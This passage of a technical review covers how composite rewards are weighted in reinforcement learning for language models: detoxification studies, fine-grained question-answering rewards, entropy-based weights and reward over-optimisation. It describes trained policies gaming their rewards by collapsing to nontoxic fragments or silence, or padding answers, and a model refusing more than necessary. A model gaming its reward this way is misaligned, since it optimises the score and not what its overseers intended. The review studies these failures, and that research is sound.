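A weight that produces a compromise can also be hard to find, even when one exists. Suppose the reference model gives two replies with equal probability, one scoring 0.9 on non-toxicity and 0.3 on relevance, and the other scoring 0.3 and 0.9. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always gives the first reply if the weight on non-toxicity is even slightly above one half, and always gives the second if it is slightly below. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, raising that weight from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the probability of the first reply from 0.35 to 0.65. With β = 0.01, the same change raises it from 0.002 to 0.998. *SURF* (2026) addresses the general form of this problem,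 in which the solutions for a series of weights cover some parts of the Pareto front densely and others sparsely.

Other scalarisations can reach policies in a dent in the Pareto front, but they may be less stable to optimise. The Tchebycheff rule, for instance, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from a target, so its gradient follows only the worst term and changes suddenly when another term becomes the worst. In their robotics paper *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) describe linear scalarisation as stable and say that fixed non-linear rules often have severe gradient variance.

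Under the convexity proofs, a random mixture of a civil policy and a relevant one counts as a success, even if no single reply is both. A designer who wants each reply to be reasonably civil and reasonably relevant can instead reward the lower of its two scores. If replies scored like the three policies compared earlier, this rule would select the middle one, at (0.55, 0.55), which no weighted sum would choose. Williams trained GPT-2-medium on scores for 12 principles, using seven rules to combine them, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the geometric mean. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting models, the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise.

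## Detoxification with toxicity alone and with meaning and fluency added

Detoxification is a convenient test of these predictions because researchers have trained language models both on a toxicity score alone and on a toxicity score summed with other rewards.

### Toxicity as the only reward

The clearest single-term runs come from *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which used PPO to train six small open models with the negative of a classifier's toxicity score as the whole reward. The runs were meant to test a method for inferring a model's reward from its behaviour, which required models whose true reward was known. The six were Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SmolLM with 135 and 360 million, and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model wrote about 20 tokens to continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings with toxicity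 ratings. The objective also included a penalty on reference KL, with a target for its size.

Before training, 12% to 26% of continuations of a fixed set of high-risk prompts were toxic, depending on the model. Toxicity fell steeply during the first 20 to 40 epochs, and by epochs 80 to 100 it was 2% or less in most models. Average reward and reference KL both rose and then levelled off, and the reward became less variable.

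Pythia-70M was the exception. Its toxicity fell to roughly zero early on, but its KL rose so much that Bou and colleagues suspect it moved too far from the original model. On the toxicity curves alone, it might have looked like the best of the six. Bou and colleagues read samples of the trained models' output to make sure it was still coherent.

Eliminating toxicity does not have to cost much KL. Of all the policies that never write anything toxic, the closest to the reference model is the reference model itself with its toxic responses removed and the other probabilities scaled up to fill the gap. If a share p of the responses to a prompt is toxic, each remaining probability grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), and

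KL = −log(1 − p)

The minimum KL needed to remove the toxicity is 0.13 nats per response when p, the share of toxic continuations, is 12%, and 0.30 nats when it is 26%. The average over prompts is higher if toxicity is concentrated in a few prompts, since a prompt with 95% toxic continuations needs 3.0 nats. Any KL above this minimum came from changes that were not needed to remove the toxicity.

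That KL levelled off in the other five models is only weak evidence that their training was smooth, because a KL target tends to level it off anyway. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) describes an older toxicity-only system that adjusts β during training to steer KL towards a chosen value. If *The Alignment Auditor* controls KL the same way, a rougher reward could make β fluctuate while the KL curve stayed fairly flat.

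Gradients can conflict even when toxicity is the only reward term. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-Neo-2.7B with PPO on a toxicity classifier's score and tried discarding some responses before each update. They estimated a target gradient, for instance from fresh responses to held-out prompts, and dropped any response whose gradient had a negative inner product with it. When they chose which responses to drop separately for each layer and used expected reward to define the target, the model reached standard PPO's step-80 reward about five times faster, and its final toxicity was an order of magnitude lower. *RL-IF* (2026), which tracks how training data influence a policy, reports an average speed-up of more than three times over standard training on the same model.

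These curves track only reward and toxicity, so they don't show whether KL or gradient norm became steadier. They suggest that responses scored by a single classifier can conflict enough to slow training several-fold. Gradient conflict in a composite run is therefore not by itself evidence that the extra reward terms caused it.

### What a toxicity score leaves open

A toxicity classifier may give the same high score to a thoughtful reply, a jumble of fragments and an empty reply. Only the KL penalty then favours the thoughtful one. Suppose that non-toxic replies earn 1 and toxic replies earn 0, and that a fifth of the reference model's replies are toxic and 1% are empty.

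| Policy | Average reward | Reference KL | Objective, β = 0.05 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reference model without its toxic replies | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| Always an empty reply | 1.00 | 4.61 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

With β = 0.05, always staying silent scores worse than not training. With β = 0.01, it scores much better than not training and only about 0.04 below the best policy in the table. A learning algorithm may still find silence before it finds the better policy, because it only has to raise the probability of one token at the start of the reply.

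Real classifiers also give different scores to harmless replies. If a sensible reply scores 0.95 for non-toxicity and a string of fragments scores 0.999, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the fragments relative to the sensible reply by exp(0.049/β), which is 2.7 at β = 0.05 and 134 at β = 0.01. *Adversarial DPO* (2024), which trains on preference pairs instead of a reward, warns of the same outcome, "nonsensical but nontoxic responses".

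Bou and colleagues ran into this failure when they tested their inferred rewards. They fitted a linear reward to pairs of responses, one from a detoxified model and one from the original, adding the data in five rounds. They then used the inferred rewards to train the original Llama-3.2-1B with PPO. With the first-round reward, the model's continuations had shrunk by epoch 100 to fragments such as "Edit. And" and "Mcument?)", whereas those produced with later-round rewards were fluent and on topic. The first-round reward also made training unstable and left more toxicity at the end than the classifier did.

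Each of these rewards was a single toxicity score, so the differences came from the quality of the term rather than the number of terms. A routine accuracy check might have missed the problem. Bou and colleagues found that the reward from one round of inference and the reward from all five picked the less toxic response of a pair about equally often, 76% and 75% of the time. A single reward can also fail on other tasks, as in the maths runs of *Two is better than one* (2026) that ended with no parseable answers.

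The timing of a toxicity score affects fluency too. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) compares two ways of rewarding a model for low toxicity. One scores the whole response as 1 minus its toxicity. The other scores each sentence by how much it lowers or raises the response's toxicity. The sentence scores add up to the whole-response score, apart from a constant, because each sentence's starting toxicity cancels the previous sentence's final toxicity. The two rewards therefore rank complete responses identically, yet the model trained with sentence scores reached lower toxicity in fewer steps and stayed more fluent, probably because scoring each sentence for its own effect made the updates less noisy.

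### Adding similarity to the original

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, added a second term. Their models rewrite a toxic comment so that it is harmless but keeps its meaning. The first stage is supervised training on a fifth of ParaDetox, a set of about 11,000 toxic sentences with human rewrites, after removing pairs whose meanings differ too much. In the second stage, GRPO trains the model on toxic sentences without the human rewrites, using the reward

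R = λ · NonToxic(rewrite) + Sim(original, rewrite)

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the rewrite is harmless, and Sim is the similarity between embeddings of the two sentences.

The non-toxicity term discourages copying the original, which would maximise similarity, and the similarity term discourages refusing to answer, which would score well on non-toxicity. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 test sentences when simply prompted, and 99 after GRPO without the supervised stage. A reward for non-toxicity alone would have done little to discourage these refusals.

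A large λ weakens this protection. Suppose a faithful rewrite has a similarity of 0.8 and a refusal has 0.1. The refusal gets the higher reward if its non-toxicity score exceeds the rewrite's by more than 0.7/λ, which is 0.7 at λ = 1, 0.14 at λ = 5 and 0.10 at λ = 7.

Yu and colleagues used λ = 5 after trying four values. The table gives the percentage of Llama's rewrites that a separate classifier judged non-toxic, their average similarity to the originals (times 100), and the percentage judged grammatical. The joint score is the product of the three results for each sentence, averaged over all sentences.

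| Measure | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 92.85 | 94.34 | 95.98 | 95.23 |
| Similarity | 84.54 | 83.99 | 82.39 | 82.62 |
| Fluent | 85.54 | 85.54 | 88.38 | 85.84 |
| Joint score | 67.23 | 67.52 | 69.61 | 67.26 |

Raising λ from 1 to 5 lowered similarity by about two points and raised non-toxicity by about three. Both changes are in the expected direction but small for a fivefold increase in weight. The distribution of the classifier's scores may explain why. After supervised training most rewrites are already harmless, so in many groups of four every rewrite scores close to 1 for non-toxicity, and similarity determines the ranking even at λ = 7. When one rewrite in a group is plainly toxic, the gap in non-toxicity is close to 1, which outweighs ordinary differences in similarity even at λ = 1.

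The evidence that λ = 5 is better than its neighbours is weak. Its advantage in the joint score comes mostly from fluency, which the reward does not measure. If the λ = 5 run had the same fluency as the λ = 7 run, its joint score would be about 67.6, level with λ = 3. The difference in non-toxicity between λ = 5 and λ = 7 is five sentences out of 671, and the table has only one result per setting. The column for λ = 5 is also identical to the paper's main test result, so Yu and colleagues seem to have chosen the weight on the same sentences they used for the final evaluation.

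They suggest that non-toxicity stopped improving beyond λ = 5 because the classifier in the reward is more lenient than the one used for evaluation. Toxicity that the reward's classifier misses gets no penalty, however large the reward's weight.

The next table compares the full system with its ablations and with ordinary supervised training on all the pairs.

| System | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
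|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
| Llama, prompt only | 58.27 | 52.44 | 98.98 | 30.16 |
| Llama, GRPO only | 78.09 | 70.24 | 96.86 | 52.73 |
| Llama, both stages, unfiltered pairs | 94.78 | 82.32 | 87.18 | 67.61 |
| Llama, full system | 95.98 | 82.39 | 88.38 | 69.61 |
| Llama, supervised on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full system | 93.74 | 83.93 | 87.33 | 68.26 |
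| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised on all pairs | 90.31 | 83.05 | 90.16 | 66.94 |

(Refusals count as failures in the first and last columns, but the similarity and fluency figures leave them out.)

The supervised stage makes the largest difference. GRPO alone raises the joint score from 30 to 53, but the score reaches 68 when the supervised stage comes first, even on unfiltered pairs. A weighted sum can only rank the responses the policy produces, so it helps to start with a policy that already writes reasonable ones.

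The reward has no fluency term, and Yu and colleagues credit clipping and the KL penalty with preserving fluency. On this test set, the full system still scores lower on fluency than supervised training, by 4.8 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. They acknowledge the loss and suggest that preserving meaning may make the text less natural. Human rewrites score no higher than the trained Llama, so the grammar classifier may give lower scores to the comments' informal style. Results on two other datasets were inconsistent, so the evidence for a general loss of fluency is weak. Llama lost 3.1 points on one and 0.2 on the other, while Qwen gained 3.4 on the first and did not change on the second.

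For the penalty, Yu and colleagues use an estimator known as k3. For each token it calculates

r − 1 − log r, with r = π_ref / π

This is never negative, and it is zero when the two models give the token the same probability. Its average over the policy's own samples is the KL, because r averages to 1, so the first two parts cancel. The paper inverts the ratio, printing it as π / π_ref. That version averages to the chi-squared divergence minus the KL, which is close to the KL for small changes but can become far larger when the policy favours text that is unlikely under the reference model. The inversion is probably an error in the write-up, since the experiments used Hugging Face's library with most settings at their defaults.

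β was one of the settings left at its default. Under PPO, a λ of 5 would have greatly weakened the penalty relative to the reward, but GRPO's normalisation removes the reward's overall scale. The sampling temperature, at 2.0, was unusually high. This makes the rewrites in a group more varied, so near-ties are less likely, but it also adds poor rewrites to the training data. Yu and colleagues report final scores only, with no curves of KL or gradient norm, so the effect on stability is unknown.

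### Four scores and no KL penalty

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used a longer sum and no reference penalty (β = 0). They trained a reward model to rate responses from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and added the four ratings with equal weights. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 6,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, with four responses per prompt. The table shows the ratings on 1,000 held-out prompts before and after training.

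| Model | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 7B | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| 14B | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

Every rating improved at every size. These ratings come from the reward model used in training, so they could be inflated by over-optimisation, but a small human evaluation supports them. Three annotators compared the original and trained 7B models on 100 prompts without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%. The prompts were all adversarial, so the evaluation would not show whether the model had also begun to refuse ordinary requests.

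Li and colleagues describe the reward curves as stable, without collapse or divergence. They checked drift from the original model by reading outputs instead of measuring KL divergence, and judged that the style had changed little. The meaningfulness and actionability ratings probably partly made up for the missing KL penalty, since an empty or garbled reply should score badly on both. Near-ties within a group also seem to have been uncommon, since Li and colleagues report that the standard deviation was rarely tiny. This would make sense if the four ratings tend to rise and fall together, because differences between replies on one rating would then seldom cancel differences on another.

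The paper also has the closest thing to a matched comparison between a composite reward and a scalar one. Li and colleagues trained a second reward model to predict the combined score directly as a single number, and used it to train the 0.5B model. Safety reached 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 from the four-part reward, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the model refused more often than necessary. They conclude that separate scores balance the objectives better.

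That conclusion doesn't follow from how GRPO works. Both reward models estimate the same combined score, and GRPO uses only that total. If both estimates were perfect, a given response would get the same advantage under either model. The difference must therefore come from errors in the reward models or from chance variation between runs. Learning four separate ratings may well make a reward model more accurate, which would be a good reason to do it, but this experiment does not compare safety alone with safety plus other goals.

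### The missing comparison

A brief literature search found no experiment that compares a summed reward for toxicity, relevance and fluency with a single reward under matched settings and reports KL and gradient norm for both, though one may exist. The studies above differ in too many ways to substitute for that comparison.

| | Bou and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
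| Task | Continue a prompt | Rewrite a toxic sentence | Answer an adversarial prompt |
| Reward | Toxicity | 5 × non-toxicity + similarity | Four ratings, equal weights |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO | GRPO |
| Reference penalty | KL target | β at library default | None |
| Evidence on training | Curves of reward, its variability and KL | Final scores | Reward curves |

These results show that a composite reward does not always destabilise training, since a sum of four ratings improved all four without a KL penalty, and that a single toxicity score is not always safe, since the first-round reward produced fragments. They do not show whether adding relevance and fluency to a given toxicity run would make its KL or gradient norm more or less steady. Even if Yu and colleagues had published a smoother KL curve than Bou and colleagues, the supervised first stage or the change of algorithm could have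 explained the difference.

A direct test would train one model on one set of prompts with several random seeds, first on toxicity alone and then on the sum of toxicity, meaning and fluency, with β and the spread of the reward matched as described earlier. The test would also need to log gradient norms before capping them, because logging them afterward would hide the spikes. Yu and colleagues, for example, cap theirs at 1.

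A third run could use the average of three different toxicity classifiers as its reward. This reward would have as many terms as the full sum, but all of them would measure toxicity. If the full sum were rougher than this average, competition between the goals would explain the roughness better than the number of terms would.

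## Long-form answers scored for relevance, factuality and completeness

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, released by Zeqiu Wu, Yushi Hu and colleagues in June 2023, reports a question-answering experiment in which the designer changes one reward weight, or removes one reward term, and trains again. The detoxification studies have no such experiment. This early demonstration used T5-large as the policy, which is far less capable than current models, and the answers were about a hundred tokens long.

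The questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. The model receives a question with some Wikipedia passages and must write an answer that includes useful background. Wu and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Crowd workers then marked the errors in its answers to about 2,800 further questions, and the team trained three reward models on these marks.

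| Term | Text scored | Score | Accuracy | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (also repetition and incoherence) | Sub-sentence, ending at a comma or semicolon | +1 or −1 | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| Factuality, judged against the passages | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | A real number | 70.9% of pairs | 0.3 |

The lengths of text that are scored reflect what the workers could agree on. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

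### How the scores enter PPO

Each score arrives at the last token of the text it covers. The reward at token t is

r_t = Σₖ wₖ · (score of term k, if a segment for that term ends at t) − β · log( π / π_ref )

where the last part is the reference penalty for that token. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly claims that it takes longer, so it earns 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second sentence correctly mentions the lower boiling point and earns 0.3 and 0.5, and the whole answer earns another 0.3 for completeness. A single preference model would give the answer one number, −0.35 in their illustration.

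PPO computes an advantage for each token by adding up the value function's prediction errors from that token onwards, with less weight on distant ones. The best settings found in the search used a decay of 0.95 per token for the three-term reward and 0.99 for the preference reward. Without further discounting, an error 20 tokens ahead has 36% of its full weight at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. A false sentence therefore mostly affects the advantages of tokens near it, whereas GRPO with a summed reward gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

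The relevance and factuality scores add up over the answer, so length affects the reward, and a small change in one weight can make padding increase it. For example, a true but irrelevant sentence made of two sub-sentences adds 0.5 for factuality and subtracts 2w₁ for relevance, where w₁ is the relevance weight. Leaving aside completeness and the reference penalty, including the sentence changes the reward by −0.3 if w₁ is 0.4, −0.1 if it is 0.3, and +0.1 if it is 0.2.

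### Changing the relevance weight

Wu and colleagues trained with those three values of w₁ and kept the other weights at 0.5 and 0.3. The table gives test-set results averaged over three runs. Relevance and factuality are the shares of segments that the reward models passed, and the lengths are apparently in tokens.

| Configuration | w₁ | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
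| Before reinforcement learning | – | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | – |
| Short | 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

As expected, a higher relevance weight gives shorter and more relevant answers that are less factual and less complete. Factuality goes down because a short answer leaves out background that the model could have copied safely from the passages, leaving the direct answer, where most of the factual errors occur. Wu and colleagues read 30 examples and found this pattern in 24.

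Raising w₁ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers completeness by 0.37, but lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raises completeness by only 0.10. The medium setting, which Wu and colleagues chose as the balanced one, improves factuality and completeness but leaves relevance where it was before reinforcement learning.

### Removing one term at a time

The ablation was on the development set, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

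| Reward | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three terms | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance term, the model copies long stretches of the passages, and its answers approach the 200-token limit. It answers directly but often wrongly when the factuality term is removed instead. For example, when asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, that version answered $2 billion, which is the figure in the passages for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

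The relevance term conflicts with the factuality and completeness terms, which both favour longer answers. This overlap explains why removing the completeness term does so little damage. Completeness still ends above its starting value because the factuality term rewards some of the same copying.

Removing the relevance reward lowers the share of sentences that pass the factuality check, even though factuality then has less competition. PPO maximises the total reward, which can rise with the number of sentences even when that share falls. The average sentence scores 0.54 without the relevance reward, when 77.1% of sentences pass, and 0.65 with it, when 82.5% pass. The answers without it are 1.76 times as long, so if their sentences are of similar length, their total factuality score is nearly 50% higher.

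### The comparison with a single preference reward

Wu and colleagues also trained the model on a single reward, fitted to workers' overall preferences between answers. In a human comparison on 200 test questions, the three-term model was better on 61 (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. This difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.3 on a sign test). The evidence that the three-term model gave more complete answers is stronger, at 39 wins to 19.

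The single reward also made the model write more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than it had before reinforcement learning. But the two runs differed in more than the number of rewards, and any of the other differences could explain the gap in results. The preference model behind the single reward ranked only 57.2% of answer pairs correctly, so it was much noisier than the three specialised models. It also scored each answer once at the end instead of many times along the way, and its run used a β of 0.2 instead of 0.3.

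### What the training curves show

The relevance score rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined. Completeness fell and then recovered, while factuality rose throughout. All three eventually settled. The model probably first learned to raise relevance the easy way, by writing less, and later learned that longer answers received a higher total reward. This resembles the reversal in the three-action model from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, though here no reward term collapsed.

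Wu and colleagues standardised each curve, so the plot does not show how large these movements were. A slight fluctuation in one term looks as big as a steady rise in another. Relevance finished 0.002 above its starting value on the development set, but how far it rose in between is unknown.

The paper reports neither KL curves nor gradient norms, although the reward includes a KL penalty on every token. The results also come from the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, so any later deterioration would not appear in the tables. So although the experiment shows that the reward terms compete, it doesn't show whether this competition made the updates less stable.

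Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, cite earlier work to support their statement that conflicting objectives worsen the instability of RLHF. They used the same question-answering data to test an alternative without reinforcement learning, which trains the model directly on preference pairs for one term and uses the reward models for the other terms to adjust how strongly each pair counts. In theory, this method has the same optimum as the weighted sum. Each set of weights still needs its own training run, but they report that covering a range of weights takes a third of the computation.

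### Weights chosen by hand or by search

Wu and colleagues searched for the weights and chose 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. They fixed the factuality weight at 0.5 and tried values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two, looking for a combination that improved all three scores. Fixing one weight loses little, because under PPO only the ratios of the weights to β matter, and they also searched over β.

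The compute needed grows quickly. With values 0.1 apart, this grid has 36 points, and one run took about 15 hours on two A100 processors. Running every point once would take 1,080 processor-hours, or 3,240 with three seeds each. A fourth term searched over the same values would bring the grid to 216 points.

Many designers therefore try only a few settings. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automatic checker splits each answer into T claims and finds that F of them have support on the web. The reward is

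F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three parts of the reward measure precision, detail and relevance. Relevance is included because of answers like one from an early version. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

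| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision, % | Supported claims | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

With the relevance term in place, λ controls how detailed the answers are. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds about 15 supported claims per answer, lowers precision by one point and brings the win rate below 50%. Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, although Chen and colleagues had feared it would. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, since an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5 and one with 50 true claims scores 0.98.

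The change between the second and third rows is harder to explain. When λ is 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward, whereas the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. GRPO did not magnify the small term either, because Chen and colleagues used the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With one result per setting, chance variation between runs may explain much of the jump. Their main model has λ = 0, so the detail term does not affect the headline results.

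Designers also add terms to correct whatever the main one encourages, and these corrections can favour either fuller or shorter answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a binary score for correct claims with a penalty that is lowest for rich, comprehensive answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines factuality rewards with terms for general quality and format, and a penalty for long or redundant answers. A single reward avoids weights altogether. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes one among its baselines, a binary reward that penalises any factual inconsistency in the answer.

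### Rescaling terms to a common spread

A cheaper method is to sample answers from the starting model, measure the standard deviation σⱼ of each term, and set

wⱼ = aⱼ / σⱼ

where aⱼ is the influence the designer wants term j to have. The effective weights then equal the aⱼ at the start of training.

In Wu and colleagues' reward, weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality give the two terms nearly equal influence, as measured by the standard deviation of each weighted term per sentence. In the starting model's answers, relevance scores have a standard deviation of 1.00 per sub-sentence, and factuality scores have a standard deviation of 0.87 per sentence. If each sentence has two sub-sentences and errors occur independently, the relevance term contributes 0.3 × √2 × 1.00 = 0.42 per sentence and the factuality term contributes 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.43.

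A logarithm can help give the reward terms a similar spread, as it does with perplexity. Chen and colleagues take the natural logarithm of one plus the number of supported claims, so going from 20 claims to 40 adds 0.67 to the term instead of 20. But a similar spread only equalises the terms' influence, so a noisy term counts as much as an accurate one.

### Weights from the entropy of ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, a paper at the AAAI conference, try to estimate reliability from the ratings themselves. Their reward model scores an answer from 0 to 1 on each of ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, and adds the weighted scores. The weight of rule k is

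wₖ = exp(−Hₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ / τ)

Hₖ is the entropy of the rule's ratings, −Σ p · log p, where p is the share of answers that receive each rating. It is zero if every answer gets the same rating and largest if all ratings are equally common. τ, 2 by default, controls how strongly the formula favours low-entropy rules. As τ grows, the weights approach equality.

The formula is based on an observed correlation. Li and colleagues had Llama3-70B-Instruct use ten rules to rate about 70,000 pairs of answers from two public datasets in which people had chosen the safer or better answer. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy agreed with the human choice less often, with a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. Ten rules is a small sample, but the longer version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports −0.89 with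 20 rules and a smaller rating model. The researchers argue that ratings spread evenly over the scale resemble guessing.

Li and colleagues also prove that if a rule does not rate the preferred answers higher, learning the weights from preferences leaves that rule's weight near its initial value of zero. This is true of any uninformative rule. They call such a rule "maximally entropic", but entropy does not measure how informative a rule is. A perfect judge could use the whole scale evenly and have the highest possible entropy. A rule that rates everything 1 has zero entropy and so gets the largest weight, even though it distinguishes nothing. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely in practice. The theorem therefore does not establish the link between entropy and error, which is an empirical regularity about these raters and rules and would need checking for others.

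Entropy also ignores the distance between ratings. A rule that gives half the answers 0 and half 1 has the same entropy, and so the same weight, as one that gives half 0.9 and half 1, although the first rule's ratings vary ten times as much. The formula doesn't fully offset a large spread either. With τ = 2, a rule whose ratings fall evenly on 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1 gets 43% of the weight of the 0.9-or-1 rule, but its standard deviation is 6.3 times as large, so its effective weight is still 2.7 times as large.

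The formula does help on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher.

| Weights | Accuracy, Llama3.1-8B | Accuracy, FsFairX-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One random rule | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Learned by a small network | 86.0 | – |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

The gain over equal weights is 3.0 points for one model and 5.4 for the other, concentrated in a few tasks. For Llama3.1-8B, most of it comes from questions a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rises from 79.4% to 91.9%. For the other model, the largest gain is on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where accuracy rises from 42.0% to 68.8%.

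These results are only for ranking existing answers, and Li and colleagues did not train a policy with the weighted reward. Ranking accuracy does not reliably predict training results, as with Bou and colleagues' toxicity rewards.

### When hand-set weights are enough

Li and colleagues object that searching for weights is slow, that searching on the benchmark itself leaks test data into the reward, and that the result often transfers poorly to new data. For a fixed set of reward models and a handful of terms, the question-answering experiments suggest that hand-set weights are good enough. Three values of w₁ gave Wu and colleagues three usefully different models, and Chen and colleagues found two acceptable settings among five. (Other models have ignored their weights, as later experiments on correctness and length show, and some designers adjust the weights during training.)

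Wu and colleagues examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes and found that all of them concerned background information, which w₁ is supposed to regulate. If the model were retrained to be more lenient about background, it would lead to longer answers at the same weight, and the search for weights would have to start again.

Even a change of units can undo the tuning. If engineers recoded the relevance score from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1, its spread would halve, and a weight of 0.3 would act like 0.15. The zero point would also move, so an irrelevant sub-sentence would contribute 0 to the reward instead of −0.3. The true but irrelevant sentence from the earlier example would then receive 0.5 instead of −0.1. The reward would now encourage padding, even though the classifier and the stated weight had not changed. Rescaling by the standard deviation would correct the spread but not the zero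 point, which matters here because the policy controls how many segments it writes.

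## Dialogue rewards, over-optimisation and weights adjusted during training

A weight chosen before training can become wrong during training, because a score may track quality well at first and badly later. In over-optimisation, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual way to study this, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then used the smaller models to train policies. The policies' scores from the gold model rose for a while and then often fell.

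In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the study of over-optimisation to composite rewards. To their knowledge, this was the first such study. A designer using a single reward can stop training when quality begins to fall, but when a reward has two terms, one may stop being useful long before the other, so no single stopping time suits both.

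### Where a score stops helping

The task is to write the next line of a conversation. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reads up to five lines from DailyDialog, a collection of human conversations, and its reply earns

R = w₁ · METEOR + w₂ · intent

METEOR measures how closely the reply matches the line in the transcript, counting shared words, synonyms and phrasing. Intent is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

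Moskovitz and colleagues judged quality independently by averaging six other automatic measures. Three count overlap with the transcript's line (SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU), and three measure the variety and length of the output. They scaled each measure from 0 to 1 over the range seen in the experiments. They chose these measures so that over-optimisation would occur with both rewards, and they say the score is not a model of human preferences. The experiment therefore can't show how common over-optimisation is, but it can show how two reward terms interact once it happens.

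"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first reports PPO training on METEOR alone and on intent alone, with five random seeds each and no KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. The paper calls the reward value at the peak the proxy point. The evaluation score also rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference policy grew.

To find the best pair of values, they next plotted the evaluation score from all ten runs against METEOR and intent together and fitted a smooth surface to the points. They took the surface's highest point, at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. This pair differs from the two proxy points found separately.

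Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the terms, and a small example shows how that can work. Suppose quality depends on two scores, a and b, as

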